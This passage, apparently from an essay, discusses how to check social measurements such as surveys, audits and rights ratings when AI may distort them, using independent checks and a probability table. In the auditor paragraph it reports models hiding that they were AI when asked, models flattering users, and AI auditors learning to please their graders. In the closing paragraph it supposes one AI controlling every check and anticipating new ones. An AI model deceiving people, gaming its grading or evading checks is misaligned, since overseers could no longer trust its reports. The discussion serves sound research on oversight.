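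In-person surveys keep out false respondents. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes AI respondents as virtually nonexistent in the face-to-face interviews of two long-running American surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. But interviewing in person costs more, and interviewers can invent answers. It also doesn't help if AI has already changed what the people being interviewed believe. Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that sells online surveys, told Retraction Watch that going back to in-person interviews alone would be "extremely regressive" because their samples are usually less diverse. A small in-person survey could still be used to check a large online one, much as Zhang and colleagues used theirs to calibrate their tests.

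AI auditors could examine far more records than people can. Auditors from different companies should share fewer faults than auditors from the same company, but they may still share many. Westwood told nine other models to pose as people, and seven of them also hid that they were AI when asked directly. Cheng and colleagues found flattery in models from seven developers. If two auditors overlook the same errors, the two-audit method will underestimate how many remain. Christiano adds that automated defences face the same pressures as the systems they police, so an auditor might learn to produce reports that please whoever grades it. The test with planted errors would also help here, but only if the auditor could not tell which errors were planted.

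Groups that live without AI advice could show how far it has changed everyone else's standards. If people with and without AI advisers used the same clinic and only the first group called it excellent, the advice would be a likely cause. Ibrahim and colleagues included a group without AI in their trial, but three weeks is too short to reveal slow changes in values. A community that avoided AI for decades would be more informative, but it would probably also differ from others in religion or income, and its members would still hear AI's opinions from neighbours and newspapers. Assigning volunteers at random would remove the background differences, but few people would agree to give up AI for decades.

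Records of past judgements provide another comparison. People could write down now what would convince them that their society had gone wrong, such as children no longer being able to choose an occupation, and libraries could keep copies on paper. If their descendants had lost that choice and did not mind, reading the record would at least give them a reason to ask why. It would not settle who was right, since someone writing in 1850 might have listed the freeing of slaves as a sign that society had gone wrong, and today's records will contain mistakes too. Words can also change meaning, and a reader who relies on an AI summary may never see the passage that matters.

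### How AI could improve measurement

AI could also make some measures more reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, far more than human fact-checkers could reasonably cover. On a sample that professionals also checked, the model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.84. Similar tools could count how often newspapers in every country criticize the government, which would help check the ratings by V-Dem's experts.

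A high correlation does not rule out bias. If a model rated every claim 10 points too high, its ratings would still correlate perfectly with accurate ones. Researchers would still need people to check some of its work, preferably without seeing its answers first.

AI may be especially useful against drift in coders' standards. Human coders cannot return to the standards of 1985, but researchers can store a language model and use it again decades later. If the same model graded human rights reports from different decades, any change in the scores would come from the reports and not from the grader. The reports would still vary with how hard monitors looked, and the model would keep the prejudices of the year it was trained.

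Simulating survey respondents is a less promising use of AI. A government that had lost its household surveys might ask a language model to answer as a poor farmer or a city teacher would. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an earlier study that compared language models' answers with the views of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The answers differed substantially from the groups' views, and telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. The paper argues that adding people's attitudes and moral views makes simulations more accurate, but collecting those views requires asking real people. A model's answers also wouldn't reflect a recent local change, such as a well drying up last month, unless someone had given it that information.

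### A reply to total scepticism

A check can be useful without being perfectly independent, so the readings could still have some value even if AI eventually corrupted every channel, as a sceptic could argue it might. The table extends the earlier example. Each case starts from even odds and assumes that all the readings are good.

| Evidence | Chance in a good world | Chance in a bad world | Probability of a good world |
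|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted survey | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| One independent check | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| One check, with a 50% chance that AI has corrupted it | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Two fully independent checks | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| Two partly independent checks | 81% | 18% | 82% |
| A second check that copies the first | 90% | 30% | 75% |

In the row for partly independent checks, if the first check is wrong in a bad world, the second has a 60% chance of also being wrong, instead of 30%. The pair still gives more information than one check. Even if there is a 50% chance that AI has corrupted a check, a good reading from it raises the probability of a good world to 60%. A good reading is uninformative only if it is equally likely in a good world and a bad one, and the sceptic would need a reason to believe this about every channel.

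The readings might not be trustworthy if one AI system controlled the surveys, the sensors and the auditors, and could anticipate each new check. People could not rule this out by collecting more good readings. They would be in a better position if they had set up separate checks earlier, while they could still test how often each one failed.
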